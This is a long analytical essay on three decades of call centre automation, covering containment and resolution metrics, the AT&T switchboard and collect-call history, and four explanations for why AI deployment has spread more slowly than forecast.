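# Two decades of call centre automation and what they show about the speed of AI deployment

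## What call centres do and how their automation is measured

A call centre, or contact centre, handles customers' calls, chats and emails in volume. Banks, phone companies, utilities and government agencies run call centres or pay other firms to run them, and people contact them to check a balance, query a bill, report a fault, complain or cancel. For more than thirty years companies have tried to automate part of this work, first with phone menus, later with scripted chatbots, and since about 2023 with programs built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Each wave spread more slowly, or replaced fewer people, than its promoters forecast. Because call centres measure almost everything they do, they have a long and fairly detailed record of how companies and customers responded to automation, which can help in estimating how fast more capable AI will spread.

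### The work and who does it

*The Global Call Centre Report* (Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, 2007) presented the first large international survey of the industry. It covered 2,477 centres with about 475,000 employees in 17 countries. The figures are old and came from managers, but they describe the industry well as it was before chatbots.

At the typical centre a call took 190 seconds to handle, and that number varied surprisingly little between countries. Two-thirds of centres belonged to the company whose customers they served. Subcontractors ran the other third, but their centres were larger and employed 56% of the workforce. Subcontracting matters for automation because it separates the firm that wants a cheaper service from the firm that employs the staff, and the contract between them often sets out procedures in great detail. Offshoring, the move of support work to countries with lower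 wages, was less common than its reputation suggests. Across all countries, 14% of centres served mainly foreign customers, though in India the figure was 73%.

Automation appeals to call centres mostly because it can save money. Labour made up about 70% of costs at the typical centre in richer countries. The typical centre also lost 20% of its staff a year, with a range from 4% in Austria to 40% in India, and Holman and colleagues thought managers had probably under-reported turnover. Finding and training a replacement cost about two months' pay, or three to four months' including the newcomer's slower work. Turnover also means that a manager who stops replacing leavers can shrink a centre by a fifth in a year without making anyone redundant, so time saved by automation can reduce the wage bill fairly quickly.

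The jobs were also already partly scripted. Two-thirds of human agents (the people who answer customers) worked in jobs that combined limited discretion with frequent monitoring. A company that has written scripts for its staff has already done some of the work needed to program a machine to answer customers.

Some customers only need something looked up. Phone menus usually handle bills, balances and PIN resets, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *How Automated Contact Channels are Evolving*, an undated trade magazine article. Complaints and cancellations need somebody who can judge whether the customer is right and has the authority to offer a refund. The three-minute average covers both kinds of call.

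### Three generations of automation

- About 1990: phone menus. The caller presses keys, or in later versions speaks, to move through a fixed tree of options. The industry term is interactive voice response, or IVR. Peterson and Suhm (2005), in *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit*, a patent they applied for in 2002, put the arrival of touch-tone menus more than a decade earlier.
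- Mid-2010s: scripted bots. A chat or voice program matches the customer's request to one of a fixed list of purposes and then follows a written script. Facebook opened its Messenger app to company chatbots in April 2016, which gave many firms a reason to try one.
- From 2023: LLM support agents. These programs run on a large language model, compose their own replies and may act on a customer's account, for instance by changing an address or issuing a refund. They followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

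The generations overlap, and one phone line can combine more than one. In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, put a bot on its national helpline, according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* by AARP, an American organisation for older people. The bot opens with "How can I help you today?", and a lawyer whom AARP interviewed describes it as generative AI. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit of the helpline by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, reports that the bot answers 74 frequently asked questions. It sounds like the third generation to callers, but a fixed list of questions is closer to the second.

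### Containment and resolution

The figure companies quote most often is containment, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human agent. It is easy to measure because the phone system already logs which calls it transferred to agents. Its weakness is that it includes customers who gave up or whose problem was otherwise left unsolved.

The SSA helpline received about 94 million calls in the year to September 2025. Automation handled 35 million of them (37%) and employees handled 33 million (35%). Callers abandoned another 23 million (25%), and 3 million (3%) got a busy signal. If containment counts every call that never reached an employee, including abandoned calls and busy signals, the rate is about 65%. The auditors reported the categories separately, but a company that reported only containment would show just the 65%.

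Those totals include calls like those of an 84-year-old Alaskan whom AARP interviewed. She rang Social Security repeatedly to change her bank details without ever getting through to a person, and every one of her calls counts as contained under the definition above. She says a callback she asked for never came. A US senator's office eventually sorted out the problem.

The 37% figure needs some care because, until April 2025, the agency counted each response from the phone menu as a call. A caller who asked about two things was counted twice, and the auditors vouch for that count only from May onward. The agency offers a survey after calls, and 87% of respondents said one contact had settled their issue. Callers who dealt only with automation do not get the survey, so it does not show whether automation helped them. A legal-aid lawyer told AARP that the bot sometimes hangs up on clients as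 if it had answered their question, and such calls may well look like successes in the log.

Customers care about resolution, the share of contacts that solved the problem, but the industry has long confused it with containment. Peterson and Suhm complained that ordinary phone-menu reports counted any call that ended inside the menu as "resolved", whether or not the caller had learned anything useful. Contact Center Pipeline still defines containment as the percentage of calls "resolved without human intervention", and reports rates from 35% to 85% across the companies it studied. Some of that spread must come from differences in why customers call, since a bank gets more balance enquiries than a hospital does. The containment figures alone don't show how much of it comes from people hanging up.

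Resolution rates are also an imperfect measure because each vendor chooses its own definition. Intercom, a software company that sells an LLM support agent called Fin and charges by the outcome, counts a resolution when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer was satisfactory or leaves the conversation without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution". Many customers who leave this way got what they wanted, but others leave to seek help by phone. A user of Intercom's forum noted in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) that Intercom cancels the resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, but not if the customer emails or rings three days later.

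The obvious remedy is to check which customers come back. New York City's draft rules would make businesses count contacts from customers who had used the automated system in the previous 72 hours, according to the Chatbots Behaving Badly blog post *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*.

Containment can also understate a system's value. If a phone menu collects a caller's account number and then transfers the caller to a human agent (a handover), the call counts as a containment failure. But the agent no longer has to ask for the number, which saves seconds that add up over millions of calls.

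### Agent time saved

Peterson and Suhm, whose patent went to the American phone company Verizon, wanted one number that would ignore callers who gave up and include calls that the machine only helped with. They chose the time of human agents, since that is where most of the money goes. For any one task:

automation benefit = automation rate × agent time saved

The automation rate is the share of calls involving a task in which the system actually completed it. The agent time saved is how long a human agent would have taken to do the same task. Together they measure the saving in handle time, which is the time a human agent spends on one contact, including work after the call such as typing up notes. The total saving is the sum of the savings on each task, such as identifying the caller, sending the call to the right team, reading out information or making a transaction. If the menu sends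 a caller to the wrong team, the saving is negative, because the first agent wastes time before passing the call on.

Measuring the automation rate accurately takes work. *System and method for assessing a call center*, the companion patent by Peterson, Suhm and colleagues, describes recording calls from beginning to end, including any conversation with a human agent, and noting what each caller turned out to want. If a caller goes through the same menu several times and then asks an agent for something the menu offers, the menu has failed, regardless of what its log shows.

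The first patent illustrates the difference with 3,636 calls to a hypothetical centre. The phone menu fully served 2% of callers, and 18.7% abandoned the call without achieving anything useful. Containment would therefore be about 21%, and nearly all of those callers had given up. The menu also captured the account number in 41.5% of calls. At 15 seconds each, that saved about 6 seconds per call when averaged across all callers. The total saving for all tasks was 13.4 seconds per call, which would be about 7% of human agents' time on the 190-second call in the Global Call Centre Report.

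An invented example shows how the formula works for a whole centre. If a centre takes 1,000,000 calls a year at 4 minutes each, its agents do about 66,700 hours of work. If 30% of callers want their balance and the system completes half of those requests, human agents take 150,000 fewer calls. At 4 minutes each, that saves 10,000 hours, or 15% of the total.

Suppose a fifth of those 150,000 callers ring back, perhaps because they did not trust the figure or had a second question, and speak to a human agent for the usual 4 minutes. Their calls use up 2,000 of the hours saved, leaving 8,000, or 12%. The formula has no term for repeat calls, so someone has to count them separately.

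Two more invented assumptions widen the gap between the figures. The first is that another 100,000 callers hang up inside the menu and reach a person later, which raises containment but saves nothing. The second is that a balance enquiry takes a human agent 2 minutes instead of 4, which seems likely because it is one of the simplest things a customer can ask.

| The invented centre | Result |
|---|---|
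| Containment, with 100,000 callers giving up in the menu | 25% of calls |
| Time saved, if every completed call stays solved | 10,000 hours (15%) |
| Time saved, if a fifth of those callers ring back | 8,000 hours (12%) |
| The same, if a balance call takes only 2 minutes | 4,000 hours (6%) |

Nothing about the technology changes from row to row. A manager could truthfully report 25% to the board while the staffing budget moved by 6%. (If the 100,000 never rang again, the centre would save their minutes too, which may be part of the reason containment remains popular.)

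Peterson and Suhm describe two ways to estimate the ceiling on automation. The more careful way is to listen to a few hundred conversations with human agents and time each part that a machine could have handled. The quicker way is to sort calls by topic and count every call on a suitable topic as one the machine could help with. Predictions of job losses based on lists of call topics use this second method. In Peterson and Suhm's example, it gives a ceiling of 71.5% of calls for delivering information. They call such estimates much more optimistic and advise discounting them more heavily, because some callers on any topic need something the system cannot give them.

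Promises to buyers can be larger than this arithmetic supports. McKinsey's *Transforming interactive voice response systems in utilities*, a typical example, reports that better phone menus can cut a utility's total call-centre costs by 10% to 30% in three to six months by raising containment by 5% to 20% and automated identity checks by 15% to 25%. If those increases are percentage points, labour is 70% of costs, a call lasts 190 seconds and identifying a caller takes the patent's 15 seconds, the saving is roughly 4% to 15%, about half of what McKinsey suggests, even if every contained call stays solved. McKinsey's figures are still possible, since utility calls may be longer and 15 seconds is a deliberately cautious estimate, but reaching them would require nearly everything to go right.

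Each generation of call centre technology has come with similar promises, and each time use has lagged behind them. The reasons are still disputed. They matter beyond call centres because some of the possible causes would disappear once a system became good enough, while others would slow the adoption of a far stronger system just as they slowed that of the phone menu.

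## Four explanations of the slow pace

There are four main explanations for why call centre automation has lagged behind its promises: the technology was not good enough, organisations change slowly whatever the technology can do, customers resist it and laws restrict it, and human labour is too cheap to be worth replacing. More than one can be true, and all are consistent with the slow pace so far, but they imply different things about what will happen when the technology gets much better.

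Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and tasks after it first works. Deployment friction is whatever delays or limits the use of a system that can already do the task. People who blame the technology for the slow pace think friction has mattered little, because no system could really do the job. Those who blame organisations, customers or prices think a system could do the job well and still go unused for years.

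### The technology was not good enough

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on the Dwarkesh Podcast, put this view bluntly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He called talk of slow diffusion "cope", an excuse people use to avoid admitting that the models can't yet do most jobs.

Patel takes his main argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes. Skilled and experienced immigrants find work as soon as they arrive in a new country, without anyone redesigning the economy for them. A machine that could do what they do should fit in as easily. Patel expects it would fit in more easily, since it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and absorb what other copies of itself had learned there. Hiring people is also risky because employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, whereas a company that has vetted one AI can start a second copy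 and expect the same abilities. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so Patel concludes that if they aren't buying AI labour on a similar scale, it must be because the AI is not as good.

Patel also points to the AI labs' revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks companies would spend trillions on a machine that matched them, yet he put the labs' revenue at a ten-thousandth of those earnings. His estimate of the gap looks too large. Anthropic's revenue alone reached $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), a write-up on the forum LessWrong, and tens of trillions divided by ten billion is a few thousand. His argument still holds with the smaller figure, but the gap was closing fast, since Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year.

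Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said AI would struggle with part of her work, judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model would be easy to train. Patel thought this missed the point. Each lab prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will face some other small judgement tomorrow, so nobody will build a training pipeline for every one. People are valuable because they can learn such things from a sentence of explanation. Call centre work also depends on small local facts. If the tracking page for one depot is wrong this week, a human agent needs to hear about it only once.

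The comparison with hiring suits call centres especially well. The turnover and subcontracting that Holman and colleagues found mean that companies routinely let strangers deal with their customers, often people employed by another firm and sometimes in another country. Companies that replace staff this readily seem to have no deep organisational reason to reject a capable machine.

#### How errors compound

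A system can impress people in a demonstration and still fail at the job, partly because a mistake at any step of a task can spoil the result. To handle a refund, an LLM support agent has to identify the customer, find the order, check the returns policy, work out the amount, issue the payment and record what it did. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

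| Success rate at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

A system that gets each step right 95% of the time fails about 40% of ten-step tasks, which few companies would accept. At 99% it fails about 10%, and at 99.9% about 1%. Going from 95% to 99% therefore removes three-quarters of the failures on the whole task, though it is a gain of only four percentage points on a test of single steps. This gives people who attribute the slow pace to the technology a reason to expect a long period in which better models seem to change little, followed by a short one in which they become usable.

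The formula underestimates the success rate of a system that checks its own work. If the system notices and fixes half of its errors, a 95% success rate per step becomes 97.5%, and success on ten steps rises from 60% to 78%. Customers catch some errors too. For example, most people will object to a refund for the wrong pair of shoes.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the reliability of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did general assistant tasks and an airline customer service simulation, in which a model talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings, issue refunds and process cancellations. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions and deliberately made some of the software tools fail. Over two years of releases, reliability improved moderately on the customer service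 tasks and barely at all on the general assistant tasks, while accuracy rose much more. The newest models broke the simulation's rules far less often than the older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common remaining violations.

The customer service result rests on only 26 tasks, because nearly half of the original 50 contained errors, and on a single way of connecting the models to their tools. Its source is unexpected, however, because Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, are the best-known advocates of the rival view that organisations set the pace.

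Their measure of consistency shows why an average success rate can mislead a buyer. They compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average the results over all tasks. Two systems could each get 90% of requests right. The first always handles nine kinds of request correctly and always fails on the tenth. It scores 1, and a company can route the tenth kind to human agents. The second fails on one attempt in ten at random, whatever the kind of request. It scores 0.64, and sorting requests by topic won't help. It is safe to run unsupervised only if it can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Recent models had generally become better at this on the customer service tasks.

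#### What it predicts

In December 2025 Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another 5 to 10 years, and he thought that by 2030 the labs would earn hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all knowledge work. He claimed that if a system could learn a job as a new employee does, firms would adopt it faster than they hire people. This implies that decades of slow progress in call centres are very weak evidence of how fast such a system would spread.

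When Patel put this to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in February 2026, Amodei agreed only in part. He said that adoption was fast but not infinitely fast, and that even a good product takes a lot of selling. Amodei has a commercial interest in saying that customers are rushing to buy, which makes his concession somewhat more credible.

### Organisations change slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they put it in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed whole economies but took decades to do so.

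Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, and it may require new company structures, norms and laws. A laboratory can speed up invention without speeding up the rest, because people and companies still have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

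Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned entire factories around production lines, and then changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers to match.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down, so developers may have to learn it sector by sector or even company by company. They name customer service as a task that is far less dangerous than driving, but where mistakes are still serious enough that a system can't simply learn by trial and error on real customers.

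This argument does not depend on today's models being weak. Interest in the essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) told readers who had come round for that reason that they might not have understood the thesis. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote again in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that people have to build products, change workflows and get through regulation before a new capability has an economic effect. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but still expected human and organisational change to set the pace more than progress in capabilities.

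#### AT&T and the telephone operators

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from the telephone switchboard, a forerunner of the call centre. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T, which dominated the American telephone system for a century, took so long to replace the operators who connected calls by hand. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in June 1978.

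AT&T should have automated quickly. It had money, enormous scale and capable managers, and it made its own equipment. It also had a pressing reason, since operators made up more than half of its workforce and the company feared running out of suitable young women to hire.

At first the machines were inadequate. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s produced neither real savings nor better service than operators gave. But AT&T had also designed its entire business around operators connecting each call. Operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets, helped callers who did not know the number, and dealt with emergencies. Telephone sets, directories and prices were all designed for operator service. Subscribers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which was impossible on a dial with only digits until AT&T printed letters beside them. Exchanges needed new equipment and sometimes new buildings,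 and state regulators had to approve new prices. Newspapers reported the job losses each time a city converted, and Congress eventually held hearings.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show how such links can block automation. A firm carries out several activities, each with a task of its own, and one common task (here, connecting calls) that enters into all of them. Automating either task lowers the cost of an activity by α/2. The cost also falls by β if the activity's own task and the common task use matching technology, either both manual or both automatic. Take a starting cost of 1, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.15 as invented values:

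- everything manual: 1 − 0.15 = 0.85
- only the common task automated: 1 − 0.10 = 0.90
- everything automated: 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65

A firm that automates only the switchboard raises its costs, even though the machine does its own task more cheaply. Converting everything would cut costs by almost a quarter, but the firm must pay for the whole conversion. Automating the common task alone loses money whenever β is larger than α/2. A firm in this position can reasonably wait, perhaps for years, until a better machine or a larger market makes conversion worthwhile. A call centre might reach the 0.90 line by putting a fluent bot in front of billing and returns systems that only human agents know how to use.

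The researchers used AT&T's own list of large cities and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find when 688 cities converted, up to April 1940, since local papers told readers when to start dialling. They then used the censuses of 1910 to 1940 to compare employment before and after conversion in cities of up to 100,000 people, with cities that had not converted as the benchmark. The number of operators fell by nearly 50%, less than the 70% to 80% that AT&T's engineers had expected. Companies still wanted people for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and they hired more clerks and mechanics, so total telephone employment fell by about 30%. *Answering the Call of Automation*, a companion study by Feigenbaum and Gross, found that a decade later the displaced operators were more likely to have worse-paid jobs or none.

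Reorganisation explains only part of the delay. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities had at least some dial service, compared with only 7% of cities outside the top 500. Feigenbaum and Gross explain this by the number of possible connections, which grows with the square of the number of subscribers. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, so a machine that makes each one cheaper saves a great deal in a city but very little in a small town. They therefore attribute roughly the first 30 years of the delay to organisational and technical causes, and the next 60 to economic ones.

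Smaller, independent phone companies, mostly in small towns and rural areas, offered automatic calling long before AT&T's subsidiaries did, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. They struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock, and they probably had much less to reorganise. The bank dates the Bell System's first fully automated office to December 1921, later than the first dial service in Norfolk.

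AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and Feigenbaum and Gross concede they cannot say how competition would have changed its pace. But state-owned telephone services were similarly slow to automate. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's transition lasted from 1912 to 1991.

#### Whether AI is a fair comparison

Critics mostly attack the comparison with earlier machines. A mechanical switch could not redesign a numbering system or teach subscribers to dial, but an AI that can do an office job might also do much of the reorganising, as Patel's picture of a machine reading the company's files suggests. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, goes further. The group expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, until current estimates of what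 it can't do no longer apply. The two sides still disagreed about this when they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together for Asterisk. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by another critic, argues that gradual effects at the start do not prove that AI will follow the course of past technologies.

Feigenbaum and Gross also mention hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics, which spread fast because farmers and doctors had to change little else. The pace of automation in call centres therefore depends largely on how closely customer service resembles connecting calls at AT&T. Reading out a balance involves little else in the company, but settling a disputed bill can involve payment records, stock, fraud checks and someone with the authority to refund or waive a charge.

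If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a much better model will make little difference to a company that has not reworked the systems and rules behind its call centre. Companies using the same model should get very different results, new firms with nothing to rebuild should automate first, and the industry as a whole should take decades to do so.

### Customers and the law resist

Some of the resistance may come from outside the company. Rabanser and colleagues contrast coding assistants with customer service chatbots. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their errors because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. When a chatbot deals with a customer alone, nobody checks its answers before the customer receives them. A system that is right 90% of the time can be a useful assistant, they argue, but unacceptable when it works alone. The company is also responsible for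 the chatbot's mistakes, as a British Columbia tribunal confirmed in one case.

Automating a type of call makes financial sense if the saving per call is larger than the rate of extra errors multiplied by their average cost. In an invented example, a human agent costs $6 a call, a machine costs $1, and the machine makes a serious mistake in two more calls out of every 100. The company saves $5 a call, so automation loses money once the average mistake costs more than $250. A wrong balance may cost no more than a second call, but a missed fraud report or bad advice about insurance cover can easily cost thousands. The same company could sensibly automate its balance line this year and refuse to automate its fraud line for a long time.

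Better machines make fewer mistakes, so this explanation is so far only a stricter version of the complaint that the technology is not good enough. It differs in claiming that people still resist a machine once it is as good as a person. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people resist even though they are safer than human drivers, and also mention bans on legal advice from AI. They list regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political pushback among the things that hold AI back.

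A company has reason to judge a machine more harshly than a person with the same error rate, because a faulty program can mislead everyone who asks the same question until somebody notices, while a careless human agent misleads one caller at a time. Good test results may also overstate how well a program will work in use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet spotted the illness. A manager who knows this could reasonably keep human agents on risky calls long after a vendor cites figures to argue they are unnecessary.

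The other half of this explanation is that people want to deal with a person. Somebody with a complaint may want an apology, an exception to the rules or someone to hold responsible, and an accurate answer from a machine may not give them any of these. AT&T met the same preference when subscribers had to start dialling their own calls. Operators had given the telephone service a human touch, some subscribers were upset at the change, and the company had to make arrangements for those who refused to dial.

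People eventually learned to dial their own calls, and hardly anyone now misses the operator. The main question is whether customers object to machines themselves or to the bad service machines have given them. Someone who shouts "agent" at a phone menu may have learned that the menu never helps. To find out, a researcher would have to offer people a machine and a person who solve the problem equally well, and tell them which is which.

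If people dislike machines as such, automation will stall once more capable systems have taken over simple, low-risk contacts. Human agents will keep the rest, partly as insurance, even where the machine makes fewer errors. The pace will depend on court decisions, new rules and changing habits, and will increasingly differ between countries with different laws. A ruling on who pays when the model is wrong would matter much more than a new model release.

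### Prices decide

Even when the technology works, the organisation is ready to use it and customers don't mind it, a company may still find that people are cheaper. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the American investment firm Apollo, is the most prominent recent advocate of this explanation. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* (Rogelberg, 2026), a *Fortune* article, describes his argument and supports it with wage figures. Call centre workers in the Philippines earn between about $243 and $1,948 a month, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the United States.

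If a human agent takes 2,000 calls a month (about 105 hours of talking at the typical 190 seconds each), the wage comes to $1.43 a call in the United States and between 12 and 97 cents in the Philippines. Suppose a machine attempts every call, finishes half and passes the rest to human agents. It saves half the wage, so to be worth using it must cost less than 72 cents per attempt in the United States and less than 6 cents at the bottom of the Philippine range. These sums leave out buildings, managers and recruitment, which raise the threshold, and the cost of installing the machine and correcting its errors, which lowers it. Even so, software that saves money in the United States can lose money in the Philippines.

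Offshoring has therefore competed with automation. For decades, a company could cut the cost of its calls by sending them to people abroad who could already answer them, without waiting for machines to improve. Moving a call to a cheaper country also reduced the amount that automating it could save.

The AT&T case is a partial test of the role of labour costs. The company's own records list rising wages and a shortage of operators among its reasons for automating. Yet Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women already had jobs, a rough sign of a tight labour market, did not convert any sooner. Market size predicted conversion much better.

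#### The Jevons paradox

Slok's main argument is that AI increases demand for customer service by making it cheaper. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that James Watt's steam engine, which used coal more efficiently, had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper power. In 2026 Slok argued that companies were likewise responding to the lower cost of each call by paying for more service, and noted that call centre employment in the Philippines had nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025. He expects companies to serve more customers, open more channels and reach markets that were not worth the expense before.

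Total human work is the number of contacts multiplied by the human time each one takes. If AI cuts that time by 30%, contacts must rise by 43% to keep the same number of people busy. A 50% cut requires twice as many contacts, and a 90% cut ten times as many. Economists would say the elasticity of demand must be greater than 1, meaning that a 1% fall in price brings more than a 1% rise in quantity.

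Companies certainly ration service now. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, notes in *The Internet Ruined Customer Service. AI Could Save It* that Hermès can afford to give its few rich customers a concierge, while ordinary customers of Delta or Verizon get a phone tree. The US Social Security helpline gives a rough idea of how much demand can go unmet. If its staff had also answered the 26 million calls that ended in a hang-up or a busy signal, their workload would have grown by 79%, enough to keep them just as busy even if each call took 44% less time. This overstates the unmet demand, since many of those calls must have come from people who tried several times.

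The comparison with coal is the weak point. Better steam engines still burned coal, so more steam power always required some coal. The comparison holds for human agents only if each extra contact still takes some of their time. If machines handle the extra contacts alone, customers get more service without adding to human agents' work. a16z, which has no incentive to play down the growth of AI service, accepts the conventional view that support staff numbers will fall. Most people ring a company because something has gone wrong, and cheaper support does not make that happen more often.

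Slok's supporters can answer that earlier forecasts of this kind have failed. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said radiology would one day no longer need people. Over the following decade the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 10%, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist Rogelberg interviewed.

The two price arguments, which people often confuse, imply different levels of AI use in offshore centres. If cheap labour is holding automation back, these centres should be using little AI. If the Jevons paradox is at work, they should be using a lot of it and still hiring. Manila's growing workforce is consistent with both explanations, and also with jobs simply moving there from richer countries. Most of the growth Slok cites came before any LLM support agent existed.

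Both arguments imply that, for more capable AI, cost per solved problem matters more than ability. As that cost falls, automation should reach expensive American and European centres first and the cheapest offshore centres last. The number of contacts should also rise, so jobs should disappear more slowly than tasks do. If Slok is right, the number of jobs may even grow.

### Where the predictions differ

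| Explanation | Prediction for more capable AI | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The technology was not good enough | Once a system can do the whole job, including learning local rules, most companies adopt it within a few years. | Systems that solve problems as well as human agents do, at a lower cost, still handle few contacts many years later. |
| Organisations change slowly | Even very capable systems take decades to spread. Firms that rework their processes go first, and a better model alone changes little. | Large, established companies move most contacts to AI within two or three years of a model's release, with little reorganisation. |
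| Customers and the law resist | Machines take simple, low-risk contacts. Human agents keep the rest, even where machines make fewer errors, until rules and habits change. | Customers who know they have a machine choose it as readily as an equally effective person, and companies automate risky contacts under existing law. |
| Prices decide: cheap labour | Automation moves from high-wage to low-wage centres as the cost per solved problem falls. | Low-wage centres automate as early as high-wage ones, or companies keep expensive staff where AI is clearly cheaper. |
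| Prices decide: the Jevons paradox | Cheaper service brings many more contacts, so human work shrinks far less than automation alone would suggest, or grows. | The cost per contact falls sharply, the number of contacts hardly changes, and human agents' hours fall in step with automation. |

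## What limited phone menus and scripted bots

Some of the phone menus, speech recognition systems and scripted bots that companies installed before 2023 worked almost immediately, while others struggled with much the same technology, which was weak by later standards. Comparing them helps to separate the first two explanations, weak technology and slow-changing organisations.

### Collect calls at AT&T

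The person who answers a collect call pays for it, so they have to agree to the charge first. AT&T's operators asked for that agreement until 1992, when the company announced that a computer would do it. AT&T planned to cut 3,000 to 6,000 operators by the end of 1994 and to close 21 of its 31 operator offices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators*.

The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T Operators Try to Pull Plug On Technology* described how a computer handled collect calls. The caller dialled 0 and a long-distance number, and the computer asked what kind of call it was. If the caller said "collect", the computer asked for a name and recorded the reply. It then dialled the number, announced a collect call, played the recorded name and asked whether the other person would accept the charges. It connected the two people if the answer was "yes" and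 told the caller about the refusal if it was "no".

The task suited a computer unusually well. By dialling 0 before the number, callers had already shown that they wanted one of a few special kinds of call. The computer had to recognise only the names of four of these, the word "operator", and later a yes or a no. It could play back the recording of the caller's name instead of recognising it.

Wilpon, who worked at AT&T, reports in *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* (1994) that in 1985 the company began studying how to handle calls with speech recognition. Early trials showed that about 20% of callers' replies contained something besides the expected word, such as background noise or a whole sentence like "I want to make a collect call please". Many recognisers of the time assumed that callers would say only words on a set list. In 1990 AT&T developed word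 spotting, which picks out a listed word from whatever surrounds it. In field trials the system completed about 95% of the calls that suited speech recognition.

Difficult calls went to a human operator. Callers could say "operator" at any point, and the computer also brought an operator onto the line when it couldn't match a noise or phrase. Most errors therefore delayed the caller by a few seconds and took a little of an AT&T operator's time. Some could be worse, and Lauren Weinstein, a telecommunications consultant, warned in the Los Angeles Times that the computer might take "I don't know" for "no" and hang up.

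Wilpon estimated that automating operator services was worth well over $100 million a year, and that AT&T's system would handle more than 1 billion calls a year by the end of 1993. If the whole saving came from those calls, it was about 10 cents a call, so the system was valuable mainly because AT&T had so many calls. AT&T planned to cut between 17% and 33% of its 18,000 operators, a much smaller share than one would expect from the 95%, presumably because operators also handled many calls that didn't suit the system.

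AT&T had taken almost 60 years to convert its exchanges to dial telephones, but it planned to install this system across the country in about two years. Much less had to change this time because machines already connected long-distance calls, and the new system took over a single short conversation without affecting telephone numbers or the equipment in people's homes. This fits Feigenbaum and Gross's account that automating a task is most worthwhile when the tasks around it are already automatic. The technology explanation better fits part of the seven years between the first study and the launch, since early recognisers could not handle ordinary sentences.

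### The same technology on harder tasks

Japan's telephone company, NTT, had used an even simpler design since 1981 to give bank customers their balances by phone. Its system recognised 16 words (the ten digits and six commands), which customers spoke one at a time in reply to fixed questions. By the early 1990s it served more than 600 banks and handled over 360 million calls a year, with a recognition accuracy of 96.5%. Wilpon attributed part of its success to the banks sharing one network, which meant customers had to learn only one procedure. Speech was essential because more than 80% of Japanese phones in 1981 had rotary dials, which cannot send touch tones. Even so, only about a quarter of customers chose speech over other methods.

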